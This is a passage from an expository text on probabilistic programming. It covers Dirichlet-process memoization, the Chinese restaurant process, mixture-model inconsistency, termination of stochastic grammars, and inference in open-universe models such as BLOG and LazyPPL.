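Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues then use the Dirichlet process to define a looser kind of memoization, called DPmem. It keeps a separate stick for each input, so a call sometimes returns an old value and sometimes draws a new one. With alpha = 0 it always reuses the first value, as `mem` does, and as alpha goes to infinity it becomes an ordinary function that draws a new value on every call. Two calls with the same input pick the same piece of the stick with probability 1/(1 + alpha). For a fair coin with alpha = 1, two calls therefore agree with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, halfway between 1/2 for the ordinary coin and 1 for the memoized one.

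### The Chinese restaurant

An equivalent method generates the same values without breaking a stick. Goodman, O'Donnell and Tenenbaum, in *Non-parametric models*, describe it with the usual picture of a restaurant with infinitely many tables. Customers choose tables by the rule that Carbonetto and colleagues used for candy colours. When N people are already seated, the next customer starts a new table with probability alpha/(N + alpha) and otherwise joins an occupied table, with probability proportional to the number of people there. Everyone at a table eats the same dish, which stands for the value they share.

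With alpha = 1, the first customer starts a table with probability 1, the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of tables after n customers is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is about 2.9 after 10 customers, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. For other values of alpha the number grows roughly like alpha × log n. New tables become rare, but they never stop appearing.

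The probability of a seating arrangement doesn't depend on who arrived when, even though the rule seems to favour early customers because big tables attract more people. With three customers and alpha = 1, the chance that the first two share a table and the third sits alone is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The chance that the last two share a table and the first sits alone is also 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

### When order doesn't matter

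A random sequence is exchangeable if reordering its results doesn't change their probability, but the results need not be independent. Freer and Roy (2009), in *Computable de Finetti measures*, give the example of Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and after each draw we put the ball back along with another of the same colour. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and black, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The draws are not independent, because drawing a red ball makes red more likely on the next draw.

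De Finetti's theorem explains where this dependence can come from. Any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as though a hidden quantity were drawn at random and every result were then generated independently, given that quantity. For this urn, the hidden quantity is the weight of a coin, with all weights between 0 and 1 equally likely. Averaging the probability of two heads and a tail in a given order over those weights gives 1/12 again. For the restaurant, the hidden quantity is the broken stick with its values, and the restaurant rule describes what an observer who can't see the stick should expect next. The theorem requires an infinite sequence. If we draw both balls without replacement from an urn holding one ball of each colour, the colours are exchangeable but always differ, whereas two flips of a coin of any weight can match.

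A pure function always returns the same output for the same input, so a programmer can understand one part of a program without tracking everything that ran before it. A coin flip can't have this property. For Church, Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues propose replacing it with exchangeability, which means that if a program evaluates an expression several times in the same setting, the order of the evaluations doesn't affect the distribution of the results. DPmem is exchangeable even though it remembers earlier values, but a counter that returns 1, then 2, then 3 is not.

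Freer and Roy made the theorem usable by programs by proving that one can compute the distribution of the hidden quantity from any program that generates an exchangeable sequence of real numbers. A computer could then take code that keeps updating a shared record, as the restaurant does, and rewrite it to draw the hidden quantity once and make all later draws independently, even in parallel. Tables of relations between objects have a different symmetry, and *On the computability of graphons* (2018) suggests that programming languages may need special support for it.

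### Finding groups from who talks to whom

The infinite relational model uses a Dirichlet process to assign each person to a class, and memoization makes the assignment permanent. A second memoized function gives each ordered pair of classes a probability that a member of the first talks to a member of the second. The code doesn't specify the number of people or classes.

Goodman, O'Donnell and Tenenbaum ran the program on twelve facts about six people. Tom, Fred and Jim talk to each other, as do Mary, Ann and Sue, but in the six cases observed across the groups, the women don't talk to the men. Inference recovered the two groups. With their settings, the facts are 400 times as probable under the two groups as under a single class, but the restaurant rule makes one table of six 30 times as probable as these two particular tables of three. Combining the two ratios makes the two groups about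 13 times as probable as a single class.

### How many kinds are there?

In BLOG's urn, the number of balls was unknown but finite, so we could ask for the probability that there were exactly three. A Dirichlet process assumes infinitely many kinds from the start, nearly all of which have not yet produced an observation. The only number left to infer is how many kinds the observations so far came from.

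With little data, the two assumptions can be hard to tell apart. If an urn holds three balls, ten draws with replacement reveal 2.9 different balls on average, about the same as the expected number of tables after ten customers. After 1,000 draws, the number of different balls is still three, while the expected number of tables after 1,000 customers is 7.5. Unlimited growth seems reasonable for words in a language or topics in a newspaper, but not for aircraft in a patch of sky.

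Many researchers have nonetheless used Dirichlet processes to count a finite number of groups. They fit a mixture model, in which each observation comes from one of several components, such as bell curves with different centres. They then count the clusters, which are the components that produced at least one observation. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, describe a case from population genetics. Researchers used software based on this method to find out how many populations 216 sampled impalas belonged to, and biologists later used it on organisms from avocados to geckos. Such studies can influence conservation policy.

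Miller and Harrison proved that, when the concentration is fixed and the data come from finitely many components, the inferred number of clusters generally doesn't settle on the true number, however much data there is. They work through the simplest case in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013). All the data come from one bell curve and the model uses bell curves of exactly the right width, but the probability that there is one cluster still goes to zero as the data grow.

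With alpha = 1, the restaurant rule puts 100 customers at one table with probability 1/100, and 99 at one table and one alone with probability 1/99. The data provide little evidence against the lone customer, because a single observation fits a curve of its own about as well as the shared one. This possibility alone keeps the probability of one cluster below about 74% in the long run. Splitting off two, three or four observations adds terms in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

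Miller and Harrison call this a misapplication of Dirichlet processes rather than a defect in them. The same models estimate the overall shape of the data very well, because an extra component with almost no weight hardly changes the shape, even though it increases the count of components.

### Repairing the count

Miller and Harrison prefer to put a probability distribution on the number of components, much as BLOG's number statement does. They object that simply ignoring tiny clusters means abandoning the model, and that it is unclear what model, if any, would justify doing so. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) showed that models with such a distribution have their own restaurant rule, so existing software needs only small changes. Such models also make tiny clusters much less likely. If 100 observations fall into two clusters, one of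 them contains a single observation about 20% of the time under the Dirichlet process, but only 2% of the time under a standard version of the alternative. In simulations with three true components and up to 1,000 observations, the alternative settled on three, while the Dirichlet process kept producing small extra clusters.

Another remedy keeps the Dirichlet process but infers alpha from the data. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that this can recover the true number of clusters, with alpha shrinking towards zero as data accumulate. Miller and Harrison's simulations also inferred alpha but still produced extra clusters. The findings are compatible because the general proof covers only components that have a limited range and don't overlap, which excludes the bell curves in the simulations. In one worked case, the proof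 also needs a prior that favours small values of alpha far more strongly than Miller and Harrison's did.

Statisticians now use both remedies. *CliPS* (2026) lists them alongside a third, which is to deliberately fit a finite mixture with too many components and infer how many contain data. A method by Guha and colleagues instead corrects the result after fitting, and *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends it to other models.

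All this assumes that the components have the right shape. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the shape is even slightly wrong, a model with a prior on the number of components also fails, because the probability of any particular number goes to zero as the data grow. If a real group is slightly lopsided, for instance, the model needs more and more symmetrical curves to match it. This is a serious objection to the preferred remedy, because real groups are never exactly bell-shaped.

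It may be better not to rely on the number of clusters. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, studied data from K true components, with alpha fixed. When alpha is large enough, the number of clusters keeps growing like log n, as it does in the restaurant before anyone looks at the data. But the share of observations outside K main clusters shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data cuts that share roughly tenfold. Someone who wants to know which animals belong together can mostly ignore the observations outside the main clusters, provided the curves have the right shape, which Ascolani also assumes.

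## How do stochastic grammars generate structures of unlimited size?

A stochastic grammar uses a short list of rules to generate structures whose parts can be nested to any depth, such as sentences and formulas. A Dirichlet process, by contrast, can generate an unlimited number of species but gives each animal only one label. Small changes in the probabilities of a grammar's rules can determine whether it generates short sentences or endless ones.

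The usual version is the probabilistic context-free grammar. It has terminals, which are the words of the finished sentence, and nonterminals, which stand for types of phrase. Rules say what can replace each nonterminal, and the probabilities of the rules for any one nonterminal sum to one. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule depends only on the nonterminal and not on anything around it. O'Donnell, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Fragment Grammars*, use a small example, slightly shortened here:

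```
S  → NP VP                       (sentence)
NP → D N                         (noun phrase)
VP → V NP  |  V diligently       (verb phrase)
D  → the  |  a
N  → chef  |  omelet  |  soup
V  → cooks  |  works  |  makes
```

The grammar generates a sentence by starting with S and replacing nonterminals until only words remain. The replacements form a tree whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it. If the alternatives on each line are equally likely, "the chef cooks the omelet" has probability (1/2)³ × (1/3)³ = 1/216.

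This grammar generates only 126 sentences, including "the soup works the omelet". Adding the rule NP → NP "and" NP would make the number infinite, because a noun phrase could then contain other noun phrases.

O'Donnell and colleagues write stochastic grammars in Church by turning every nonterminal into a function. Calling the function picks a rule at random and then calls the functions for the nonterminals in that rule. The grammar is therefore a recursive probabilistic program, and each tree it generates is a trace of one run.

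### Will it ever stop?

The smallest grammar that shows the danger has one nonterminal and one word:

```
S():
    if flip(p): return S() followed by S()
    otherwise:  return "a"
```

With probability p a sentence splits into two sentences, and otherwise it ends as the letter a. Chi and Geman, in *Estimation of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, use this example to show that a grammar can lose probability to infinite trees. Let xₕ be the probability that the tree is complete within h levels, with x₀ = 0. The program either stops at once or splits, in which case both halves have to be complete within one level fewer:

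xₕ₊₁ = (1 − p) + p × xₕ²

For p = 0.6 this gives 0.4, 0.496, 0.548, 0.580 and so on. The probability of ever halting is the limit x, which has to satisfy x = (1 − p) + px². We can rewrite that equation as

(x − 1)(px − (1 − p)) = 0

so x is either 1 or (1 − p)/p. The sequence climbs from zero and can't pass the smaller solution, so the halting probability is min(1, (1 − p)/p). A program has almost-sure termination if it halts with probability one, and this one does exactly when p is at most one half.

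The mean length m follows from a similar argument. A run produces one letter with probability 1 − p, and two sentences of mean length m with probability p:

m = (1 − p) + 2pm, so m = (1 − p)/(1 − 2p) when p is below one half

In *Precise n-gram Probabilities from Stochastic Context-free Grammars*, Stolcke and Segal (1994) set up one such equation per nonterminal to find how many times a word is expected to appear in a sentence. The equations are linear, so the method also works for large grammars.

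| p | Probability of halting | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | infinite |

At p = 0.5, every run stops with probability one, but long sentences are common enough that the average length is infinite. Half the sentences are a single letter, about one in 18 has more than 100 letters, and about one in 177 has more than 10,000.

At p = 0.6, a third of all runs never finish. If we condition on halting, the chance that a tree begins with a split is 0.6 × (2/3)² / (2/3) = 0.4, and the same holds at every later S. The finished sentences therefore have the same distribution as those of the grammar with p = 0.4, with a mean length of 3. Chi proved in *Statistical Properties of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* that, in general, discarding the endless runs leaves a distribution that the same rules can generate with different probabilities.

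### Grammars with several symbols

With more nonterminals, no single p decides the matter. In the following grammar neither symbol ever turns directly into itself:

```
C  → NP surprised NP
NP → the chef               (probability 1 − r)
NP → the claim that C       (probability r)
```

The grammar generates clauses such as "the claim that the chef surprised the chef surprised the chef". Each clause contains two noun phrases, and each noun phrase contains another clause with probability r, so a clause directly contains 2r clauses on average. If r is 0.3, the number of unfinished clauses shrinks on average and the program halts. If r is 0.6, the number grows on average, and the program finishes a clause with probability 4/9.

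Mathematicians call this a branching process, and they use the same theory for populations in which each individual has a random number of children. Booth and Thompson (1973), in *Applying Probability Measures to Abstract Languages*, worked out when the probabilities of a grammar's rules define a proper distribution over its sentences. The test uses a matrix whose entry for row A and column B is the average number of Bs that appear when the program rewrites one A. For the clause grammar it is

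| | C | NP |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0 | 2 |
| **NP** | r | 0 |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the long-run growth factor per step, here √(2r). *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states that the grammar halts with probability one if this eigenvalue is below 1, and with probability less than one if it is above 1. The theorem does not cover an eigenvalue of exactly 1, because that value does not determine whether a grammar halts. The grammar that splits with probability one half has eigenvalue 1 and halts with probability one, while a grammar whose only rule is S → S also has eigenvalue 1 and runs forever.

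### Grammars fitted to data

People usually estimate rule probabilities from a collection of sentences with their trees. They count how often each rule occurs, which gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the probabilities under which the collection is most likely. Chi and Geman asked whether a grammar fitted this way could still run forever.

When the one-letter grammar is fitted to finite trees, it finishes generating with probability 1. A finished tree with n letters contains n − 1 splits and n endings, so splits make up (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of the choices, which is less than half. Chi and Geman proved that every context-free grammar fitted to finite trees also finishes with probability 1. Their result extends to a standard method for fitting grammars to sentences without trees, provided no rule produces an empty string or only replaces one nonterminal with another.

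Chi later strengthened the result by showing that, under the same proviso, the branching rate of a fitted grammar is strictly below 1. This rules out the case p = 0.5, where the mean length is infinite. Each rule also appears as often per tree, on average, in the fitted grammar's output as in the data. For instance, if the sentences in the data average 25.5 letters, the fitted value is p = 24.5/50 = 0.49, and the grammar with p = 0.49 generates sentences with the same mean length.

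However, a grammar can match the data's averages and still fit the data poorly. If every sentence in the data has exactly three letters, the estimate is p = 0.4, and the fitted grammar produces single-letter sentences 60% of the time. The guarantee also applies only when p is estimated by counting, and a programmer who sets p = 0.6 by hand gets no warning that it no longer holds.

### Reusing whole phrases

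A plain grammar builds every phrase from its parts each time, so "a chef" has the same probability no matter how often it has already been generated. Adaptor grammars remove this restriction by applying a looser memoizer, similar to DPmem, to every nonterminal. A call to NP then either returns a complete phrase from memory or builds a new one and stores it.

Fragment grammars, which O'Donnell and colleagues introduced, can also store incomplete phrases. When the program builds a new item, it flips a coin for each part to decide whether to store the finished words or leave a slot. The stored item might be "a chef", "a" followed by any noun, or any article followed by "chef".

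We can see the difference after a single phrase, "a chef", if the program memoizes only noun phrases, reuses the stored phrase half the time, and starts with all articles and nouns equally likely.

| Next phrase | Plain grammar | Adaptor grammar, having stored "a chef" | Fragment grammar, having stored "a" + noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| a chef | 1/6 | 7/12 | 1/4 |
| a soup | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| the soup | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

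Observing "a chef" makes "a soup" less likely in the adaptor grammar, but can make it more likely in the fragment grammar, because a stored "a" with an open slot for the noun covers both phrases. The best items to store depend on the data. Three repetitions of "a chef" favour storing the whole phrase, while "a chef", "a soup" and "a omelet" favour storing "a" with the open slot.

O'Donnell and colleagues ran their model on 78,838 sentences of telephone conversation. The model stored many medium-sized pieces. It used each piece less often than a plain grammar uses each of its rules, but it needed fewer choices per sentence. This shows that the model finds a compromise between memory and computation, but not that people make the same compromise.

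They also taught 308 people an artificial language of two-syllable sequences. In some versions one syllable always came first and many different ones came second, which should encourage learners to store the first syllable with a slot after it. Across nine versions, the participants' later choices between new sequences had a correlation of 0.97 with the model's predictions. But in every version participants also tended to prefer sequences with an unfamiliar first syllable. The model did not predict this preference, and the correlation does not reflect it because it was constant.

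In 2009 it was unclear under what conditions adaptor and fragment grammars with recursive rules are well defined, so O'Donnell and colleagues used only grammars without recursion. Their examples therefore show how memory can make phrases reusable, but generating structures of unlimited size still requires recursion in the underlying grammar.

### Grammars that generate models

A grammar can generate code or formulas instead of sentences. It then gives a prior distribution over models, and we can condition on data to learn which models are plausible.

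In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum describe a generator for handwritten characters. It chooses a number of strokes, divides each stroke into smaller movements and decides where it attaches to earlier strokes. The result is a program that draws the character slightly differently on each run. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the system had to find another example of it among 20 candidates. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. The nesting is shallow, since characters are made of strokes and strokes are made of movements.

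*Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) uses a recursive grammar to generate formulas for time series. A formula is either a basic pattern, such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle or noise, or a combination of two smaller formulas, such as their sum or product. The smaller formulas can also be combinations, so formulas can nest to any depth. For example, a formula for airline traffic that grows over the years and peaks every summer needs at least a trend and a cycle.

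This has the same form as S → S S, so the earlier results apply. A simplified version has three equally likely basic patterns and two equally likely ways to combine them. If the program combines with probability 0.4, the average formula contains three basic patterns. Adding a particular pattern to a formula multiplies its prior probability by 0.4 × 1/2 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.04, so the data must be 25 times as probable under the longer formula for the two to have equal posterior probability. The grammar itself thus produces a preference for simple models, without a separate penalty for length.

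Such a grammar can partly handle unknown kinds of structure, since nobody has to list the formulas in advance. But it can't add new basic patterns, so a series that doesn't fit any combination of the existing ones will get a bad explanation, as the flock of birds did on the radar.

### Every recursive call must produce output

*Stochastic Summaries* (Stanek and Murali, November 2026) presents a system that learns recursive probabilistic programs from examples of tree-shaped data, such as database queries. Its language, Tali, is more flexible than a context-free grammar because functions can pass information down the tree. For instance, a program for sorted lists can pass each number on as the lower limit for the next.

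To score a candidate program, the system needs the probability of each observed tree, and recursion can make that an infinite sum. Here is a version of their example, with fair coins:

```
list():
    if flip(1/2): return a coin flip followed by list()
    if flip(1/2): return the empty list
    otherwise:    return list()
```

The last line starts again without having produced anything, so a list containing just "heads" could come from a run with any number of restarts. The runs without restarts have total probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the sum over all runs that produce this list is 1/9. Any sum that stops at a finite number of restarts is less than 1/9.

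Tali's type system, a set of rules that the computer checks before running the program, rejects that last line. It requires every recursive call to first produce a piece of output, such as a list element or tree node. The size of an observed tree then limits how many calls could have produced it, so the system can add up the probabilities of all possible runs exactly, though this can still take a great deal of computation.

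The rule doesn't guarantee that programs halt. A function that outputs a zero and then calls itself obeys the rule but never finishes, and a tree-building version of S → S S with p = 0.6 obeys it but may never finish. The probability of a finite tree can still be calculated, because the calculation ignores any run that has departed from the tree. But a program that rarely finishes is a poor generator, so Stanek and Murali run each candidate with a time limit and penalise it according to how often it fails to finish.

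They tested the system on trees from 21 known programs and compared it with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, trained on the same trees. With 100 examples from the simpler recursive programs, the learned programs typically fell short of the true ones by 0.03 nats per tree, a unit of log-probability. A transformer trained from scratch fell short by 0.56, and one first trained on random trees by 0.21. (The figure for the programs covers only test trees that they could generate, which was over 99% of them.)

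The advantage disappeared when a node had to hold a total for everything below it. With 300 examples, the programs fell short by 1.93 nats and the transformer trained from scratch by only 0.64. By design, the program has to output a node before it generates the node's subtree, so it can't calculate the total from the subtree's contents.

The same split appeared on real data. The learned programs generated valid database queries 40% to 48% of the time, compared with at most 21% for transformers trained on equally little data. Part of that gap arises because the transformers had no mechanism for enforcing syntax. On regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, the programs followed nearly all the local rules. But 77% of their references back to an earlier group pointed to one that was not yet complete, compared with 25% to 39% for the transformers. Tali is therefore a good way to learn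 nested structure from a few hundred examples when each part depends mainly on what is above it.

### A type that records the chance of stopping

*Probabilistic Simple Types for Almost-Sure Termination* (2026) uses types to provide the guarantee that Tali lacks. The system covers loops but not recursive functions. A type lists the ways a piece of code can end and the probability of each. A loop gets a type only if its probability of repeating is fixed and below one.

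The main example is a loop that returns "heads" with probability 1/2, returns "tails" with probability 1/4 and otherwise repeats. To remove the repeats, we divide the other two probabilities by 3/4, so the loop's type is 2/3 heads and 1/3 tails. The list program above adds an element, stops or restarts with the same three probabilities, so we can replace it with a program that adds an element with probability 2/3 and stops with probability 1/3. The new program generates the same lists, and Tali accepts it.

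The paper proves that the probabilities in a type add up to a lower bound on the program's probability of halting. If they sum to one, the program halts with probability one. No algorithm can recognise all programs that halt with probability one, so any checker that accepts only such programs must reject some of them.

Even an accepted program can take infinitely long on average. In one example, the program flips a fair coin until it comes up tails. After each heads, it doubles the work that a stored function will do, and after the tails it runs that function. The program gets n heads before the first tails with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and then does 2ⁿ units of work, so every n adds 1/2 to the average. Programs built only from simple choices and loops, which can't modify functions in this way, always have a finite average running time if their types sum to one.

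The type system also rejects loops whose chance of stopping changes from round to round. Some of these should be rejected because they may never halt. For example, if the chance of stopping is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/16, squaring each time, the loop runs forever with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × …, or about 35%. But the system also rejects loops that become more likely to stop in each round, even though these halt with probability one. The paper proposes letting types contain variables and arithmetic for the probabilities, which would allow such loops but make the types more complicated.

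## How can a finite computer draw conclusions about an infinite world?

The radar model gives every aircraft a position at every future moment, so a world with even one aircraft is too big for any computer to store. But an operator who has blips from times 0 to 3 and asks where an aircraft will be at time 5 needs only its six positions from times 0 to 5. Later positions affect neither those blips nor the answer, and the probabilities of all their possible values sum to one, so the computer can leave them out without changing the answer.

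A partial world fixes only the variables that the evidence and the query depend on, directly or indirectly. It represents all the complete worlds that agree with it. Because it includes everything its variables depend on, its probability is a simple product, like that of a complete world.

Take the urn from earlier, with one to three balls and two draws that both looked blue. If someone asks how many balls there are, the colour of a ball that nobody drew is irrelevant. The table counts the worlds that fit the evidence, with an urn of 100 balls for comparison:

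| Balls | Complete worlds | Partial worlds | Partial worlds, ignoring ball numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 72 | 30 | 6 |
| 100 | about 10³⁴ | 39,800 | 6 |

The last column stops at six because only the colour of each ball drawn and whether the draws took the same ball matter. One ball has two possible colours and two balls have four possible colour combinations, which makes six cases in total.

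Milch and Russell proved that a program can sample partial worlds and still answer a query correctly if every complete world that fits the evidence belongs to exactly one partial world, and every partial world determines the answer. The first condition is why a partial world must leave out everything irrelevant. If one partial world included the colour of an undrawn ball and another left it open, some complete worlds would belong to both, and the program would count them twice.

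### A random walk through worlds

A thousand citations have far too many partial worlds to list. Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, visits them one at a time in a random walk. The most common version, Metropolis–Hastings, starts from the current world s and proposes a new world s′ with probability q(s′ | s). It accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, [p(s′) × q(s | s′)] / [p(s) × q(s′ | s)])

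and otherwise stays at s for another step. The p terms favour more probable worlds, and the q terms correct for proposals that suggest some worlds more often than others. In the long run the walk spends time in each world in proportion to its probability, so the probability of an answer is the share of steps at which that answer is true.

The formula uses only ratios of probabilities, so the program never has to compute the total probability of the evidence, the step that makes exact conditioning require so much computation. Almost any proposals will work, provided the walk can eventually reach every world that fits the evidence. Bad proposals make the walk slow, but its long-run average is still correct.

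In an open-universe model, a proposal can add an object, remove one, split one into two or merge two into one.

### One move in the urn

Suppose the walk is at a world with two balls, where both draws took the same ball and that ball is blue. The program proposes adding a third ball. The new ball doesn't need a colour, but its presence lowers each draw's chance of picking any particular ball from 1/2 to 1/3. If both draws took ball 1, the two probabilities are:

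- two balls: 1/3 × (1/2)² × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.0267
- three balls: 1/3 × (1/3)² × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.0119

However, the partial world says only that the draws took the same ball, without saying which. That covers two numbered versions when there are two balls and three when there are three. Multiplying by these counts gives 0.0533 and 0.0356, a ratio of 2/3. If the program proposes additions and removals equally often, it therefore accepts the third ball with probability 2/3. Without the correction for numbering, the probability would be 4/9 and the walk would spend too little time at larger urns. In general, when a partial world mentions m out of n objects of some type, the correction is

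n × (n − 1) × … × (n − m + 1)

Now suppose the program adds the ball and then proposes a split, in which the second draw took a different ball from the first. It makes that ball blue or green with probability 1/2 each. The reverse move, a merge, can happen in only one way, so the q terms contribute 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2. If the new ball is blue, the proposed world has probability

6 × 1/3 × (1/3)² × 0.5² × 0.8² = 0.0356

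which is the same as before the split. The ratio is 2, and the program always accepts. A green ball requires one misreading, which makes the world a quarter as probable, so the program accepts with probability 1/2.

If some moves also change the colours of balls, the walk spends about 37%, 32% and 31% of its time at worlds with one, two and three balls. Those are the posterior probabilities we calculated by hand.

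Papers and citations work the same way, except that numbering the objects can block moves. Suppose a program always gives a new paper the lowest unused number and proposes merging paper 7 into paper 3 while no citation refers to paper 1. A later split would create paper 1 instead of paper 7, so the merge has no reverse move and its acceptance probability is zero. Milch and Russell avoid this by leaving the objects in a partial world unnumbered and applying the correction afterwards.

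The correction works only if something specific identifies each object, such as "the paper that citation 1 refers to". The statement "some paper is called *Identity*" isn't specific enough, because paper 3 and paper 7 might both have that title, and multiplying by the number of papers would then count that world twice.

Most moves take little computation even in a big world, because the factors for everything that stays the same cancel. Changing the number of papers, n, takes more. Each citation refers to any given paper with probability 1/n, so a new n changes a factor for every citation.

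### Proposals that ignore the data

Unless the user supplies better proposals, BLOG's standard engine picks one variable at random and redraws it from its distribution given its parents, ignoring the data that depend on it. In *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012) explain why this is unacceptably slow for many standard models. If an aircraft could be anywhere along a 1,000-kilometre line and a radar blip locates it to within a kilometre, only about one proposal in 500 lands close enough to have a good chance of acceptance. If the model draws two such coordinates together, the figure is about one in 250,000.

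Gibbs sampling uses the data when choosing the new value and never rejects a move. For a ball that looked blue twice, it gives blue a weight of 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 and green a weight of 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, then picks blue with probability 0.32/0.34, or 94%.

In an open universe, changing one value can change which other variables exist. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a radar detects an aircraft that is either a plane or a helicopter. Only a helicopter has a rotor length, which affects whether the radar signal contains a characteristic flash. An earlier way of extending Gibbs sampling would first add a rotor length to the current world and then compare the two types. But if the aircraft is currently a plane, the only possible rotor length is "none", which is impossible for a helicopter, so the sampler could never switch from plane to helicopter.

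Arora and colleagues instead reduce the world to the variables that exist whatever type the aircraft is. They then build a separate world for each type, drawing a rotor length only for the helicopter, and choose one of these worlds according to their weights. They proved that the method is correct for variables with finitely many values, and they report large speedups over earlier methods on several test models.

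### Computing only what the question needs

BLOG's engine uses the dependencies between variables to determine what a partial world must contain. A programming language can get a similar effect from lazy evaluation, which computes part of a structure only when the program uses it. *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (Dash, Kaddar and colleagues, 2023) presents LazyPPL, a library built on this idea in Haskell, which evaluates lazily by default.

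One example is an infinite sequence of random points on a line, such as the times at which earthquakes occur. The program randomly samples the gap before each point and adds up the gaps. If someone plots the points between 0 and 4, the program samples gaps until their sum passes 4 and then stops, even though it defines infinitely many points.

If a programmer wrote the limit of 4 into the program, every other part that used the points would have to work within it. Suppose another function squeezes the line to half its length. A plot from 0 to 4 then needs the original points up to 8, so the programmer would have to find the limit and double it. With lazy evaluation, the squeezing function turns the plot's request for points up to 4 into a request to the point generator for points up to 8.

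The program can skip unused random choices, as it does with memoized functions, but it can't skip evidence, because evidence changes the weight of a run. If every item in an infinite sequence doubled the weight, even a program that used only the first item would need the whole sequence to find the weight, which would be infinite. Dash and colleagues therefore let infinite structures in the language contain random choices, but require the program to apply evidence outside them.

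Lazy evaluation also needs a stopping rule. To assign an animal to one species, a program can check the pieces of the broken stick in order until it finds the right one. But a film can belong to several genres, and if the list of possible genres is infinite, the program cannot determine when it has found all of the film's genres. For models of this kind, Dash and colleagues switch to a method that records the features already in use, much like the restaurant's tables.

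For inference, LazyPPL treats all the randomness in a program as an infinite tree of random numbers between 0 and 1, which makes the program an ordinary function of the tree. A proposal redraws each number with some probability, say 1/2, but the computer does this only for numbers that the program reads. The acceptance ratio is the new run's weight divided by the old one's. When fitting a straight line, the program reads two numbers, the slope and the intercept. With a redraw probability of 1/2, a quarter of the proposals change both, half change one, and a quarter waste a step by changing neither.

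With hundreds of numbers, redrawing half of them at once would usually ruin a good fit. Another version therefore changes only one of the numbers that the current run used. If the current run used k numbers and the new one uses k′, the chance of picking the same number for the reverse move is 1/k′ instead of 1/k, so the acceptance ratio is multiplied by k/k′. BLOG's standard engine needs the same correction. For example, when a plane becomes a helicopter, the world gains a rotor length, so k is 1, k′ is 2, and the factor is 1/2.

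### A separate problem for each path

Another approach is to divide the program into paths. If a die sets the number of aircraft, there are six paths, each with a fixed list of hidden choices, and methods for models of fixed size work within each one. Reichelt (2024), in *Automating Bayesian Computation for Stochastic Simulators with Probabilistic Programming*, treats a program whose number of hidden variables varies as a mixture of its paths:

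P(hidden choices | data) = sum over paths of P(path | data) × P(hidden choices | path, data)

Reichelt uses variational inference, which starts with a family of simple distributions and adjusts their settings to match the posterior as closely as possible. Earlier methods adjusted one approximation for each variable, which is awkward when a variable exists on only some paths. Reichelt's method adjusts a separate approximation for each path.

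The weights of the paths are often unstable, either because the model is wrong or because the approximation is poor. Suppose two paths are equally probable, but the approximation underestimates the log-probability of the data on one of them by 2. That path's weight relative to the other falls by a factor of e², about 7.4, so its share drops from 50% to 12%. Reichelt proposes instead choosing the weights by how well the paths predict data. That may give better forecasts, but the weights are no longer the probabilities that there are two aircraft or three.

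### Training a network to guess

MCMC starts again with every new dataset. Amortised inference trains a neural network to guess the hidden choices from the data, so most of the computation happens once, in advance. A generative model can supply the training examples, because every run produces both the hidden choices and the data that result from them.

For the urn, we could generate a million runs and train a network to predict the number of balls from the two colours. When the colours match, it should learn to give the probabilities we calculated by hand. When they differ, it should give 0.274, 0.350 and 0.376 for one, two and three balls. The urn has only four possible inputs, so a lookup table would be enough, but there are far too many possible images to list in a table.

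*Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) gives an example with images in GenJAX, a probabilistic programming system that can run on graphics processors (GPUs). The network takes an image and returns the centre and spread of a bell curve for each hidden number. A program called a guide then draws the hidden numbers z from those curves. Training adjusts the network to increase

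average of [log p(z, image) − log q(z | image)]

where p is the model's probability and q is the guide's. The average can never exceed the log-probability of the image, and it reaches that value only when the guide matches the true posterior. Training thus improves the guesses without anyone having to know the right hidden numbers.

A guide of this form always returns the same number of hidden values, and a single bell curve can't represent two widely separated possibilities. The guide may also be inaccurate on data unlike its training examples. One remedy is to use its guesses as proposals in Metropolis–Hastings, whose acceptance rule corrects for bad ones as long as the guide doesn't rule out any possible answer. This is slower than using the guide alone, but the samples are guaranteed to approach the correct distribution in the long run.

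### Listening for nuclear tests

The best-known practical use of an open-universe model is NET-VISA, which detects earthquakes and explosions in data from the network that monitors compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The number of events is unknown, and about 90% of the signals that stations pick up are false alarms. The task is much like radar tracking, with seismic events in place of aircraft.

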